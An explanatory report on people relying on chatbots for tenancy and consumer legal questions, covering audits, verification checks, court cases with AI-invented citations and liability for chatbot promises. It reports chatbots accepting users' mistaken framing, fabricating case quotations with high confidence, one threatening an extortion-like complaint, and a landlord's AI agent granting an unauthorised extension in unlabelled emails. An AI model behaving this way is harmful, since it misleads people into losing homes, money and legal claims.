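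In another question, a homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o accepted this and confidently advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits doesn't need planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless a special restriction applies, such as one in a conservation area. A homeowner who saw only GPT-4o's answer would have had little reason to question the council's decision.

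### How often chatbots refer users to a lawyer

A chatbot can encourage checking by telling users to consult a lawyer. Escher and colleagues measured how often chatbots do this, and how often they give legal advice themselves. Their audit is based on 65 American court cases about non-lawyers who gave legal help. American states generally let non-lawyers explain the law, but not apply it to a client's situation. In one case, a company drafted a court document for a couple facing foreclosure and told them to file it themselves.

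The cases covered immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. For each one, the researchers described the client's problem in the first person and wrote three requests for the kind of help the court had considered. They gave each request to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, three times with the user's location and three times without, producing 26,910 responses.

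By the courts' standards, 58.4% of the responses contained legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Although 81.0% of responses mentioned a lawyer or legal aid organisation, only 61.5% clearly told the user to contact one. At least 39% of responses therefore both gave legal advice and mentioned professional help.

Newer models gave legal advice more often, and this trend was unlikely to be due to chance. They also referred users to lawyers less often, but that trend was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The drop in referrals within a conversation was much clearer. After the first reply, referrals became less common in 22 of the 23 models, typically by 12.6 percentage points. A user who later asks the chatbot to draft a document is therefore less likely to be referred to a lawyer at that point.

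The audit also compared two Anthropic models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic removed legal advice as a hazard from its published principles for Claude. That change may not explain the whole difference, because Fable 5 was also Anthropic's top paid model, while Haiku 4.5 was the default for free users. The trend across all 23 models may also partly reflect the type of model, because the oldest were all freely downloadable and many of the newest were commercial products.

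The percentages are approximate because another AI model labelled the responses. Its labels for legal advice matched those of two human reviewers less closely than the reviewers' labels matched each other. The requests were also designed to elicit legal advice, so ordinary questions might elicit less.

### What lawyers thought of the advice

Advice that only a lawyer may give can still be sound when it comes from a chatbot, so Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to read ten conversations each and judge the quality of the advice. The chatbots failed to ask for important facts and tended to accept the user's framing of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale of their home, several chatbots suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer would first have asked about their finances and whether a delay would help, for example by giving them time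 to sell the home for more money.

The lawyers also found that chatbots gave incomplete lists of immigration forms, which could lead to a rejected application, and suggested compensation demands that were too low. One chatbot threatened to complain to the insurance regulator on the user's behalf, which a lawyer warned might count as extortion. The lawyers did like that chatbots encouraged people to seek help and listed places to find it.

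The review covered only 40 conversations, none of them about tenancy or consumer law. The lawyers also judged the chatbots by the standards of a good legal service, which many users can't get. The review therefore can't show whether those users would have been better off without a chatbot.

A tenant's question can also rest on a false assumption. Suppose a landlord in England serves a section 21 notice in September 2026 and the tenant asks a chatbot, "How do I get more time to move out?" The chatbot could write a persuasive letter asking for another month without mentioning that landlords can no longer serve these notices. Checking the letter for mistakes wouldn't reveal the problem, but asking "Is this notice valid?" might.

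### Seven checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from easiest to most demanding. Which? recommends several of them, including stating the location, demanding sources and getting a second opinion.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the place, the date and the type of contract | A rule for another country or kind of tenancy | A wrong rule for the right place |
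| 2. Ask for the exact provision | A deadline with no legal source | A real provision that doesn't support the answer |
| 3. Open the official text | An invented section, or one about something else | An exception in another section |
| 4. Check where the provision applies, and since when | An outdated rule, or one not yet in force | A change recorded on a different page |
| 5. Recount the deadline | A wrong start date or a counting mistake | A wrong number of days |
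| 6. Ask again in a fresh conversation | An answer that changes | A mistake that the model repeats |
| 7. Contact a free advice service | A badly framed question, or a better remedy | A fact that the user leaves out |

Suppose a private tenant in Glasgow asks a chatbot how long they have to challenge a rent increase, and it answers "two months". The tenant suspects this is the English notice period and asks again, adding, "The flat is in Glasgow, I have a private residential tenancy, and the notice arrived on 7 September 2026." The chatbot now answers "30 days". This first check has removed the English rule, but the new answer is also wrong.

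When the tenant asks for the provision, the chatbot cites section 43N of the Private Housing (Tenancies) (Scotland) Act 2016. A citation like this can make an answer seem better researched than it is. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link made it seem as if the AI had done research, but also remembered links to websites that didn't exist.

The tenant then opens the Act on the government's free legislation website. This can show that the cited law is real but doesn't support the claim, which was the most common citation error in the Colombian test. Few people seem to open the sources a chatbot gives them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, links from the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited. For this tenant, opening the section isn't enough, because it exists and does mention 30 days.

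The fourth check reveals the mistake. Section 43N is for rent control areas, and the flat isn't in one, so the ordinary limit of 21 days applies. This is probably the hardest check for a lay reader, because the information needed may be in a note below the section or in another part of the Act. If the text is unclear, an up-to-date guide from the government or a housing charity may help.

The tenant can now recount the deadline on a calendar and get 28 September. Recounting before finding the right rule would have given the same wrong date.

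Court decisions can be harder to check than statutes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. A tenant who can't find a decision in a free database has good reason to leave it out of a letter or court document.

### Second opinions

A tenant can check an answer by asking again in a new conversation, leaving out the first answer so that the chatbot can't repeat it. Curran and colleagues found that repeated answers were more often accurate, but the method misses many errors. In Feng's Medicaid test, the models repeated so many wrong figures that asking again would have exposed at most 15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong first answers and at most 41% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

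Asking a different chatbot may not be much better. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who used other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. A second AI therefore seems to have helped people accept correct answers more than reject wrong ones. Ordinary web searches had no clear benefit, though the researchers had chosen questions for which search results were often misleading. A search that leads to the text of an Act should be more useful.

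A chatbot's confidence in an answer is a poor substitute for checking it with another source. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 77% of people said it was important to know when an AI was unsure about a legal matter. One interviewee assumed that the AI had already verified any answer it gave very confidently. But in Alrajeh's test, the models gave high confidence ratings to nearly all the citations they had made up.

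A free adviser, such as Citizens Advice or a university law clinic, can notice problems that the tenant hasn't thought to ask about. It is best to show the adviser the notice itself and explain what has happened, because a question such as "Is it 21 days?" could leave out the same facts as the original prompt. Advisers can be hard to reach and sometimes make mistakes. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* explains that a regulated law firm offers professional oversight and a complaints process, which an AI tool may lack.

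Posting the answer on Reddit is quicker, but the quality and number of replies vary by forum. Owens and colleagues found that 66% of replies in legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in technology forums. But posts in legal forums received an average of 2.5 replies, compared with 38.4 in technology forums. The people replying may not be lawyers, so a reader can at best use their replies to find out what else needs checking.

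### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every answer this thoroughly would take too long. Guidance for American lawyers, quoted in *From Process to Evidence*, makes the appropriate amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A simple calculation applies the same idea to a tenant or shopper. A check is worthwhile if

*p × L > C*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer contains a harmful error, *L* is the loss from acting on that error, and *C* is the cost of the check. This assumes that the check always finds the error in time. If it finds only a share *d* of errors, the condition becomes *p × d × L > C*.

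Suppose the Glasgow tenant could get the rent reduced by £40 a month for a year by applying in time. Missing the deadline would then cost £480. The other figures are also assumptions, since no study has measured the error rate for this question:

- The chatbot's answer has a 10% chance of containing a harmful error.
- The first five checks take 20 minutes and find 80% of such errors.
- Reaching an adviser takes two hours, and the adviser finds any error that remains.
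- The tenant values their time at £15 an hour, so the first five checks cost £5 and the adviser costs £30.
- Neither the checks nor the adviser make the tenant reject a correct answer.

The first five checks together cost £5 and prevent an average loss of £38.40 (10% × 80% × £480). They would still be worthwhile if the chance of a harmful error were 1.4%.

Consulting an adviser is worth less once the tenant has done these checks. Out of 100 such answers, 90 would be correct and 10 wrong, and the checks would expose 8 of the errors. Of the 92 answers that pass, 2 would be wrong, or about 2.2%. The table shows results for a smaller and a larger loss under the same assumptions.

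| Decision | Possible loss | Average loss prevented by the first five checks (cost £5) | Average loss then prevented by an adviser (cost £30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a faulty kettle | £25 | £2.00 | £0.54 |
| Challenging the rent increase | £480 | £38.40 | £10.43 |
| Responding to an eviction notice | £5,000 | £400.00 | £108.70 |

For the kettle, neither the first five checks nor contacting an adviser is worth the time, although a quick look at the rule might be. For the rent increase, the first five checks are worthwhile, but contacting an adviser is worthwhile only if they reveal a problem or leave the tenant unsure. For the eviction notice, the checks and the adviser are both worthwhile. Under these assumptions, contacting an adviser becomes worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds £1,380.

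Asking again in a new conversation is cheap but exposes few errors. It costs 50p if it takes two minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have exposed at most 15% of errors. At that rate, asking again about the rent increase, with no other check, would prevent a loss of £7.20 on average.

The calculation leaves out losses that are hard to price, such as the stress of moving or a child's change of school. A tenant who couldn't afford to lose £480 might also sensibly spend more on checking than the averages suggest. The assumption about false alarms is also optimistic, because in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject a correct answer.

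Acting early can sometimes replace part of the checking. If the Glasgow tenant applies to the rent officer within a week, it makes no difference whether the limit is 21 or 30 days. The tenant still needs to confirm that the rent officer is the right place to apply, because applying to the wrong body could use up the time saved.

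## What happens when people act on unchecked answers

A wrong answer harms a tenant or shopper only if they rely on it, by acting or failing to act, don't notice the mistake until it is too late to correct, and end up worse off than they would have been with the right answer. Someone who loses a case after citing invented quotations may not have been harmed by them, because the case might have failed anyway.

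### Six ways to lose out

The examples in this table are invented, but each rests on a mistake that a chatbot could easily make.

| What goes wrong | Example | Likely loss | Can the person put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed deadline | A tenant in England applies to the tribunal on the day the new rent starts | The chance to contest the increase | No, because the tribunal can't extend the deadline |
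| The wrong forum | A lodger in England takes a deposit dispute to a deposit scheme | Weeks of delay | Yes, if there is still time to go to court |
| A payment wrongly withheld | A tenant stops paying rent because the heating is broken | Arrears, and possibly the home | Sometimes, by paying before the landlord sues |
| A settlement refused | A tenant in arrears turns down a landlord's offer | The better terms | Only if the landlord repeats the offer |
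| A costs order | A litigant files court decisions that don't exist | The other side's legal fees | Rarely, once the court has ruled |
| A claim never brought | A shopper hears that an expired warranty ends all rights | A free repair | Yes, until the time limit for claims passes |

Withholding rent is especially dangerous because it can give the landlord a reason to evict. *Renters* (2024), a leaflet from the Legal Aid Society of Middle Tennessee and the Cumberlands for tenants in Davidson County, explains that a landlord can take a tenant to court over unpaid rent. The landlord can't change the locks, shut off the utilities or put the tenant's belongings on the street. A chatbot answer that mentioned only these bans would be accurate, but a tenant in arrears might wrongly conclude that they were safe from eviction.

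A refused settlement is harder to trace, because the offer usually doesn't appear in the judgment. According to *Evictions and Appeals*, a presentation by Tennessee State Courts, the landlord usually has a lawyer, who will try to make a deal with the tenant before they see the judge, and this isn't necessarily bad if the deal is reasonable and protects the tenant's rights.

Suppose a tenant owes $3,000 and the landlord offers to accept $2,000. A chatbot tells the tenant they have a 70% chance of owing nothing. Going to court then seems to cost $900 on average (30% × $3,000), so the tenant refuses the offer. If the real chance is only 10%, going to court costs $2,700 on average, which is $700 more than accepting the offer.

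AI can mislead tenants who didn't consult a chatbot themselves, as a landlord's AI agent did to a tenant in North Carolina.

### Samuel Robinson's eviction appeal

In August 2026, the Nashville television station WKRN reported on Samuel Robinson, who had appealed his eviction without a lawyer. The Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld the eviction and found that his written argument contained invented legal references with the hallmarks of AI. The details here come from a Ukrainian news site's retelling of the WKRN report, InternetUA's *Чоловік використав ШІ для оскарження виселення, але той вигадав судові цитати* (2026).

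The court decisions Robinson cited were real, but he often gave them wrong dates, invented quotations or nonexistent reference details. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a worldwide database of such filings, described three main kinds of error to Michigan Public (2025): an invented case, an invented quotation from a real case, and a real case that doesn't support the argument. Robinson's invented quotations are of the second kind, so he could have confirmed that every case existed without noticing them.

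Robinson also misquoted Tennessee law on a landlord's duty to maintain the home. Judge Andy Bennett, who wrote the court's opinion, said the quotation would certainly have been very useful to Robinson if it had been accurate. Tenants have particular reason to check a quotation that fits their case so well.

Another serious defect in Robinson's appeal was that he hadn't filed a transcript or a statement of the evidence from the lower court. An appeal court needs one of these to review what the trial judge heard. In *Clare West Et Al. v. Wayne Akard*, a landlord in Bennett had also failed to file either document, so the court presumed that the missing evidence would have supported the punitive damages against him.

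Zachary Oswald, a senior deputy director at the local Legal Aid Society, believed that Robinson had no legal defence from the moment he fell behind on his rent. If so, accurate quotations wouldn't have saved his home. Oswald worried that AI can give tenants false hope, so that they rely on its assurances instead of planning for life after eviction. Robinson may therefore have lost time he could have spent looking for another home or trying to negotiate. There is no indication in the account that a chatbot had told him to stop paying rent.

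An appeal can also be expensive. NewsChannel 5's *New Tennessee eviction appeal law could cause hardship for low-income renters* describes a state law that requires tenants to provide a year's rent to appeal an eviction, or $17,400 for a home that rents for $1,450 a month. The account of Robinson's case doesn't mention whether he had to pay anything like this.

Tennessee tenants also lose eviction appeals when no AI is involved. In *Franklin Community Development v. Darlene Lee* (Frierson), the court dismissed a tenant's appeal because her written argument didn't follow the court's rules. Chief Judge Swiney (2025) upheld a judgment against another tenant without a lawyer, who had fallen behind on rent of $1,450 a month and countersued over problems in her home. Robinson's appeal could still have failed even if the chatbot had made nothing up.

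### Did Tennessee adopt the uniform act?

Robinson's appeal relied heavily on tenant protections in the Uniform Residential Landlord and Tenant Act, a 1972 model law. According to the press account, Tennessee never adopted it.

That can't be right as it stands, because Tennessee has a statute of the same name. In West v. Akard, a trial court found that the landlord had violated the Uniform Residential Landlord and Tenant Act, which Bennett cited as sections 66-28-101 to 66-28-522 of the Tennessee Code. An annotated text of the statute, *Uniform Residential Landlord Tenant Act*, lists a 1977 law journal overview of it.

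Two mistakes could explain the confusion. Robinson may have quoted the national model law where Tennessee's text is different. A state can alter a model law's wording when it adopts it, and its courts apply the altered version. Alternatively, he may have relied on Tennessee's act for a tenancy it doesn't cover. His misquotation of the landlord's duties fits the first explanation slightly better, but a chatbot could also have garbled the Tennessee text. Without the court's explanation, it is impossible to tell which mistake he made.

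Another tenant who took the press account literally might ignore a statute that could protect them. In West v. Akard, the trial court awarded the tenants $3,000 in compensation and $25,000 in punitive damages under that statute, and the appeal court affirmed the judgment with a modification. Oswald advised Tennessee tenants to make sure that what they read online is based on Tennessee law.

### Lynn White's appeal in California

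Lynn White was also behind on her rent and had no lawyer. She lost a jury trial over her eviction, then stopped working with a local tenant advocacy network and turned to ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool. She went on to win, according to Tangermann's *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer*, which retells her story from NBC News.

The chatbot pointed out possible errors in the judge's procedural decisions, told White what steps to take and drafted her responses to the court. After several months of litigation, she got the eviction overturned and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties. She told NBC she could never have won the appeal without AI.

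White's case shows that a tenant in arrears can win on appeal, at least where the trial judge may have made a procedural mistake. Oswald's view of Robinson's case therefore doesn't apply to every tenant who owes rent. A chatbot that told all such tenants to give up would deprive some of them of a valid appeal.

Her belief that AI was essential is harder to test. The advocacy network might have found the same errors, and a lawyer might have found them sooner. NBC also interviewed several other people who had succeeded with AI, so its report can't show how many used it and lost.

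Staci Dennett, who runs a home fitness business in New Mexico, used ChatGPT while negotiating a settlement over an unpaid debt. She told it to act as a Harvard law professor and tear her arguments apart, and she kept revising until it gave her an A-plus. The opposing lawyers reportedly told her that she could work as a lawyer. Asking a chatbot for criticism is sensible because it may expose a weak argument before the other side does, but the A-plus was not evidence that the law she cited was correct.

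### A London tenant's rent reduction

The London tenant, whom Wilkins calls David, was paying the equivalent of about $3,400 a month for a one-bedroom flat when his landlord asked for another £17.92. David looked up the rents of similar homes on Zoopla, a property website. He then had an AI model draft paperwork, check his work and compile evidence that the increase was out of line with local rents.

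The tribunal agreed. It also found that he had already been overpaying, and cut his existing rent by about $279 (£208) a month.

David found the most important evidence himself. A rent challenge depends largely on what similar homes cost, and both David and the tribunal could check those figures. He didn't need to find court decisions, which is where Robinson's argument went wrong. The AI mainly saved him the work of turning the evidence into a case.

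David also had little to lose, because the tribunal can no longer set a rent above the landlord's figure. If the AI had been wrong about his chances, he would have lost only the £47 fee and some time. The proposed increase would have cost him about £215 over a year.

Wilkins describes David as one of only a few tenants to have won since the reform, so his success doesn't show how likely the average tenant is to win.

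### When a court penalises the person

A person who files invented court decisions can lose money even if the rest of the case is sound. In March 2026, a California appeal court confirmed in Sheerer v. Panas that people without lawyers can also face penalties for relying on authorities invented by AI, according to *AI Hallucinations*, part of California Attorney's Fees, a blog on legal costs. In another appeal, the court imposed penalties of $59,236 payable to the opponent and $15,000 to the court's clerk, partly for AI errors and partly because it considered the appeal frivolous.

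In August, a different California court ordered a self-represented married couple to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal. California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that the couple had relied on nonexistent legal authorities and made-up quotations. The appeal court left the amount for the trial court to decide.

Courts can also dismiss a case as punishment for false references. In April 2025, Judge Hall dismissed for this reason an injury claim that a customer without a lawyer had brought against Walmart. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that he had warned her about the references and that she gave no meaningful explanation. He also said the case was due for dismissal anyway because she had filed it improperly, so, as with Robinson, the false references probably didn't change the result.

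Most penalties are milder. Charlotin's database records the outcome of each case. Of the 50 entries dated 31 March to 8 April 2026, 35 involved people without lawyers. The table shows what happened to those 35 people.

| Outcome for the self-represented litigant | Cases |
|---|---|
| Warning or admonishment | 16 |
| No penalty listed | 9 |
| Claim or case dismissed | 4 |
| Document wholly or partly struck out, or given no weight | 3 |
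| Order to explain | 2 |
| Recommended order to pay costs | 1 |

One of the four people whose cases were dismissed also had to pay costs, which the database lists as $1. Among the 15 entries involving lawyers, two list penalties of more than $35,000. The sample covers little more than a week and all kinds of disputes, so it is only weak evidence that courts usually give people without lawyers a warning.

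A person who receives only a warning, or no penalty at all, for an AI's mistakes can still lose the case. In one of the nine cases with no penalty, the court noted the invented citations but dismissed the claim for a different reason.

### Courts and tribunals in other countries

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, gave a similar warning in May 2026. According to Charlotin, a person without a lawyer in Blanes v. Stellers Jay Academy had relied on two invented cases and misrepresented another. Charlotin also lists an Israeli case from August 2025, in which a magistrate's court in Jaffa ordered corrections to documents that contained an invented case. The entries don't show what either dispute was about.

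Canada has a more systematic record. Macintosh Zheng (2026), a former commercial litigator who now builds a citation-checking tool, searched published decisions for phrases judges use when they can't find a case. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* reports at least 211 invented cases in 111 decisions from 42 courts and tribunals. The number of such decisions rose from 7 in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with another 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

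By late October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 UK incidents of AI hallucinations or fake citations, up from the two or three he knew of when he wrote about the first in February 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that 24% of the entries come from the Employment Tribunal and 21% from the First-tier Tribunal. The First-tier Tribunal decides rent challenges in England, but it also hears many other kinds of case, so the 21% can't be read as the share of tenancy disputes. The County Court, where an English shopper would sue over a faulty washing machine, accounts for 5%.

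The three trackers use different definitions. The American figures in the table are Charlotin's, as reported in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

| Tracker | Total | Share from people without lawyers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, US cases | 1,058 by early June 2026 | About 60% | Cases where a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, and some where AI use was only alleged |
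| Macintosh Zheng, Canada | 111 from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 | 78% | Decisions that flagged nonexistent cases, whether or not the court established that AI produced them |
| Lee, UK | 100 by late October 2026 | 64% | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations |

In 82 of the 111 Canadian decisions, the court found or presumed that AI was responsible. Lee warns that being on his list doesn't prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly, and that his 100 entries may not be 100 separate judgments. His category for people without lawyers also includes lawyers who represented themselves and companies without a lawyer.

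The totals also go out of date quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave Charlotin's worldwide total as about 712 decisions in late December, about 90% of them written that year. The total had reached 1,522 by spring 2026. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the lawyers in the database for Stanford CIS (2025), noted that her sample was out of date almost immediately.

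### Why the counts can't give an error rate

The trackers count cases in which someone used false material in court, someone else noticed, and the court mentioned it in a decision that the tracker's author could find. They don't provide an error rate because they include neither the total number of wrong answers nor the total number of answers.

The number of recorded cases, *N*, can be written as

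*N = A × e × f × d*,

where *A* is the number of legal answers people receive, *e* is the share that are wrong, *f* is the share of those wrong answers that lead to a false citation in court, and *d* is the share of those citations that a court notices and records. For simplicity, this assumes that each such answer leads to a separate case.

Suppose that *f* is 2% and *d* is 50%. If people receive 100,000 answers and 10% are wrong, the tracker will record 100 cases. It will also record 100 if they receive a million answers and 1% are wrong, although the error rate is a tenth as high.

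The trackers' growth is equally hard to interpret. The increase from 7 to 80 Canadian decisions could reflect more people using chatbots, more of them going to court without a lawyer, or judges checking more carefully for invented cases. The number could have risen even as chatbots became more accurate.

The counts also don't show that people without lawyers make more mistakes than lawyers do. People without lawyers may appear more often only because they bring or defend more of the cases in some courts, a point Lee makes about his own percentages. To compare the groups, researchers would need to know how many documents each group filed with the help of AI, including the accurate ones.

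Detection also depends on who reads the filing. In 2023, a Los Angeles law firm that represented landlords in evictions cited nonexistent cases, apparently produced by AI, in a court filing. Above the Law's *Lawyer Calls Evicting People a Patriotic Duty* (2023) reports that the judge seems to have discovered the problem independently, and notes that landlords' lawyers often face tenants who have no lawyer to check the citations. If the judge doesn't check them either, a tenant could lose their home because of the other side's false citations, and no tracker would record it.

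The trackers may also miss wrong answers with genuine citations. A tenant in Glasgow who cites a real section of the Scottish act for a 30-day limit has made a serious mistake, but a search for invented cases won't find it. Charlotin's database has a category for outdated law, but it appears in only two of the 50 entries from March and April. Outdated rules could still be common in chatbots' answers, because a person who relies on one may never reach a court or may lose without the judge suspecting AI.

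The largest gap in the evidence is probably people who never file anything. A shopper who is wrongly told they have no right to a repair may throw the machine away, and a tenant who wrongly believes a deadline has passed may pay the higher rent. Neither may ever learn the answer was wrong. The record of successes is also incomplete, because someone who gets a deposit back after sending a chatbot-drafted letter has no reason to go to court.

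To measure these losses, researchers would have to recruit people who ask a chatbot about a dispute, save the answers, and follow each person until the dispute ends. They would also need a lawyer to judge what a correct answer would have changed. JUSTICE's survey found 233 people who had discussed a legal dispute with a chatbot. A study of that size could detect common losses, but if only one person in a hundred lost a home or a valid claim because of a wrong answer, it would probably include just two or three such people.

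## Who bears the loss from a wrong answer

The user bears the loss first, because courts and tribunals apply the law regardless of what a chatbot told the tenant or shopper. To recover the loss, the user has to bring a claim against someone else, and the chance of success depends largely on whose chatbot gave the answer.

Unlike a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which has no part in the dispute, a landlord's or retailer's own chatbot answers on their behalf, so its answer may count as their statement or promise. The table lists the usual routes for recovering a loss, which vary by country.

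| Who might bear the loss | Legal route | What the user must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Ask the court or tribunal to excuse the mistake | A good reason for it | Some deadlines allow no extension |
| The company that made the model | A claim for negligence or breach of contract | The company owed the user a duty and broke it, and this caused the loss | Terms that warn against reliance and cap what the company pays |
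| A business that deployed the chatbot | A claim for negligent misrepresentation, or to enforce a promise | The chatbot spoke for the business, and the user reasonably relied on it | Proving that the promise was binding or that relying on it caused the loss |
| A public body that deployed the chatbot | A claim for negligence | The same, and that the law lets people sue that body | Immunity, and the rule that officials can't change a statute by misstating it |

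Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing. A tenant who lost £480 by missing a deadline would have to weigh that sum against court fees and many hours of work.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known claim over a company's chatbot concerned Air Canada's bereavement fares. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website while looking for flights. It suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled.

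The words "bereavement fares" in that message linked to a page explaining that the airline gave no such discount after travel. The law firm Lerners notes that Moffatt didn't open the link. Air Canada refused the discount, and Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's inaccurate information as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Moffatt proved all five points and won $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*).

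The tribunal rejected Air Canada's defences. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, as Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation by its chatbot* describes, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The link to the correct policy didn't help either because, according to Business Law Today's summary, the tribunal found that a consumer can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

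The Air Canada decision is a useful but weak precedent for shoppers, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts. In Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email discussion among academics, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. A company that produced a clear contract term might do better than Air Canada did.

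If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about the fare and received the same answer, Air Canada would have made no statement. His only possible claim would have been against OpenAI, for misdescribing another company's policy.

### Laura Mack's eviction in Raleigh

Landlords now use chatbots to deal with tenants too, as Bisaha (2026) reports in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*. Laura Mack, a tenant at Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh, North Carolina, owed $3,934.17 in rent. The local broadcaster WRAL investigated her case and saw her emails. Other outlets have repeated its reports.

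On 8 November 2026, Mack received an email, signed in the complex's name, asking when she wanted to pay. She proposed the end of the month. The reply read, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works" (Miraflor, 2026, *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?*). She received an eviction notice on 16 November and had to leave on 19 November (Sarnowski, 2026, *Was a Raleigh tenant evicted because an AI assistant approved her late rent?*).

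When Mack complained, a leasing agent reportedly told her that the complex's AI agent, Olivia, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. Landymore (2026) adds in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* that Olivia's messages are normally labeled as AI, but these weren't. The emails also mentioned a hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling, which helped convince her that a person in the office was writing.

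Mack tried to challenge the eviction at the Wake County courthouse on 19 November but still had to leave that day, according to DRMahfouz's *Woman Evicted After Landlord's AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (2026), a Substack post based on WRAL's reporting. She moved to a hotel. On 2 December, Hill's *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (2026) described her as still fighting the eviction, so the court had apparently not reversed it.

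The landlord's spokesman, Alfred Leach, told WRAL on 24 November that Mack already knew about the pending eviction and that a payment arrangement "would not change the court-ordered lockout". The usual procedure helps explain this reply. According to the UNC School of Government's *After the Storm*, a landlord in North Carolina needs a judgment for possession and then a writ authorising the sheriff to remove the tenant. Both sides have 10 calendar days to appeal a magistrate's decision, according to the City of Raleigh's *Evictions and Foreclosures*. If nobody appeals, the sheriff writes to the tenant with a date to leave.

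If the notice of 16 November was the sheriff's letter, the magistrate had probably ruled by 6 November, judging by the usual procedure. That would be two days before the first email, so Mack would have to show that the landlord had promised not to enforce a judgment it had already won, which is harder than showing that it had agreed to wait for the rent.

The same dates could also help Mack. If the magistrate ruled between 29 October and 6 November, she could still have appealed when the emails arrived, and she could argue that they led her to let the appeal deadline pass.

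### A promise or a statement of fact

Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed an existing policy, while Olivia apparently agreed to something new. Mack's case therefore depends more on the law of promises than on negligent misrepresentation. In common-law countries, a creditor's promise to wait for money already due often isn't binding unless the debtor gives something in return. A court may still stop the creditor from going back on the promise if the debtor reasonably relied on it.

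Mack has good evidence that relying on the emails was reasonable. In December 2025, the complex told residents that its AI agent could handle questions about rent. This notice would support her argument that the landlord had chosen Olivia to speak for it on rent, though the landlord might answer that the notice should have made her suspect that the emails came from an AI.

Mack's loss is harder to measure. According to Bored Panda's *Woman Gets Evicted Despite Having Written Confirmation Of Rent Extension* (2026), she understood that she had until 30 November to pay or find somewhere else to live. If the landlord would have let her stay if she paid, she lost her home. If it had only agreed to delay the lockout, she lost 11 days there and the time to plan a move.

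Landlords in North Carolina can't remove residential tenants without going through the courts, according to the UNC School of Government's *Eviction Edition*. That protection probably doesn't apply here, because Colony says it had a court order.

State senator Jim Burgin's "Bot Bill" would require businesses to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. He has introduced it over the past three years without success. Disclosure might have prompted Mack to confirm the date with a person, but it wouldn't settle who pays when a chatbot makes a promise. Burgin told WRAL that notification and liability are separate questions.

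### Advice from a public body

People who rely on a public body's chatbot may find it even harder to recover a loss. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder asked a Navy employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him an outdated rule. The welder earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court refused to make the government pay, because Congress had not authorised payments to people who earned that much.

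That ruling concerns federal money, and states and cities have their own rules on when people can sue them. But a city's chatbot can't change the law any more than the Navy's employee could. A New York landlord who followed MyCity's wrong answer about housing vouchers would still have broken the law.

### What providers' terms say about legal advice

Users of general chatbots have usually accepted terms that favour the company. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American users told them not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under that clause, a tenant in Los Angeles who lost a $3,000 deposit by following the free version's advice could recover at most $100 from OpenAI.

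In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using its services to provide tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Some news outlets took this as a ban on legal answers. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed and that it would continue to help people understand legal information.

Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, a company that used Claude to give consumers legal guidance had to have a qualified professional review the output and had to disclose that it used AI. These requirements would apply to a legal-help app built on Claude, but not when a tenant asks Claude directly. Both companies revise these documents often, so the version that matters in a dispute is the one in force when the user got the answer.

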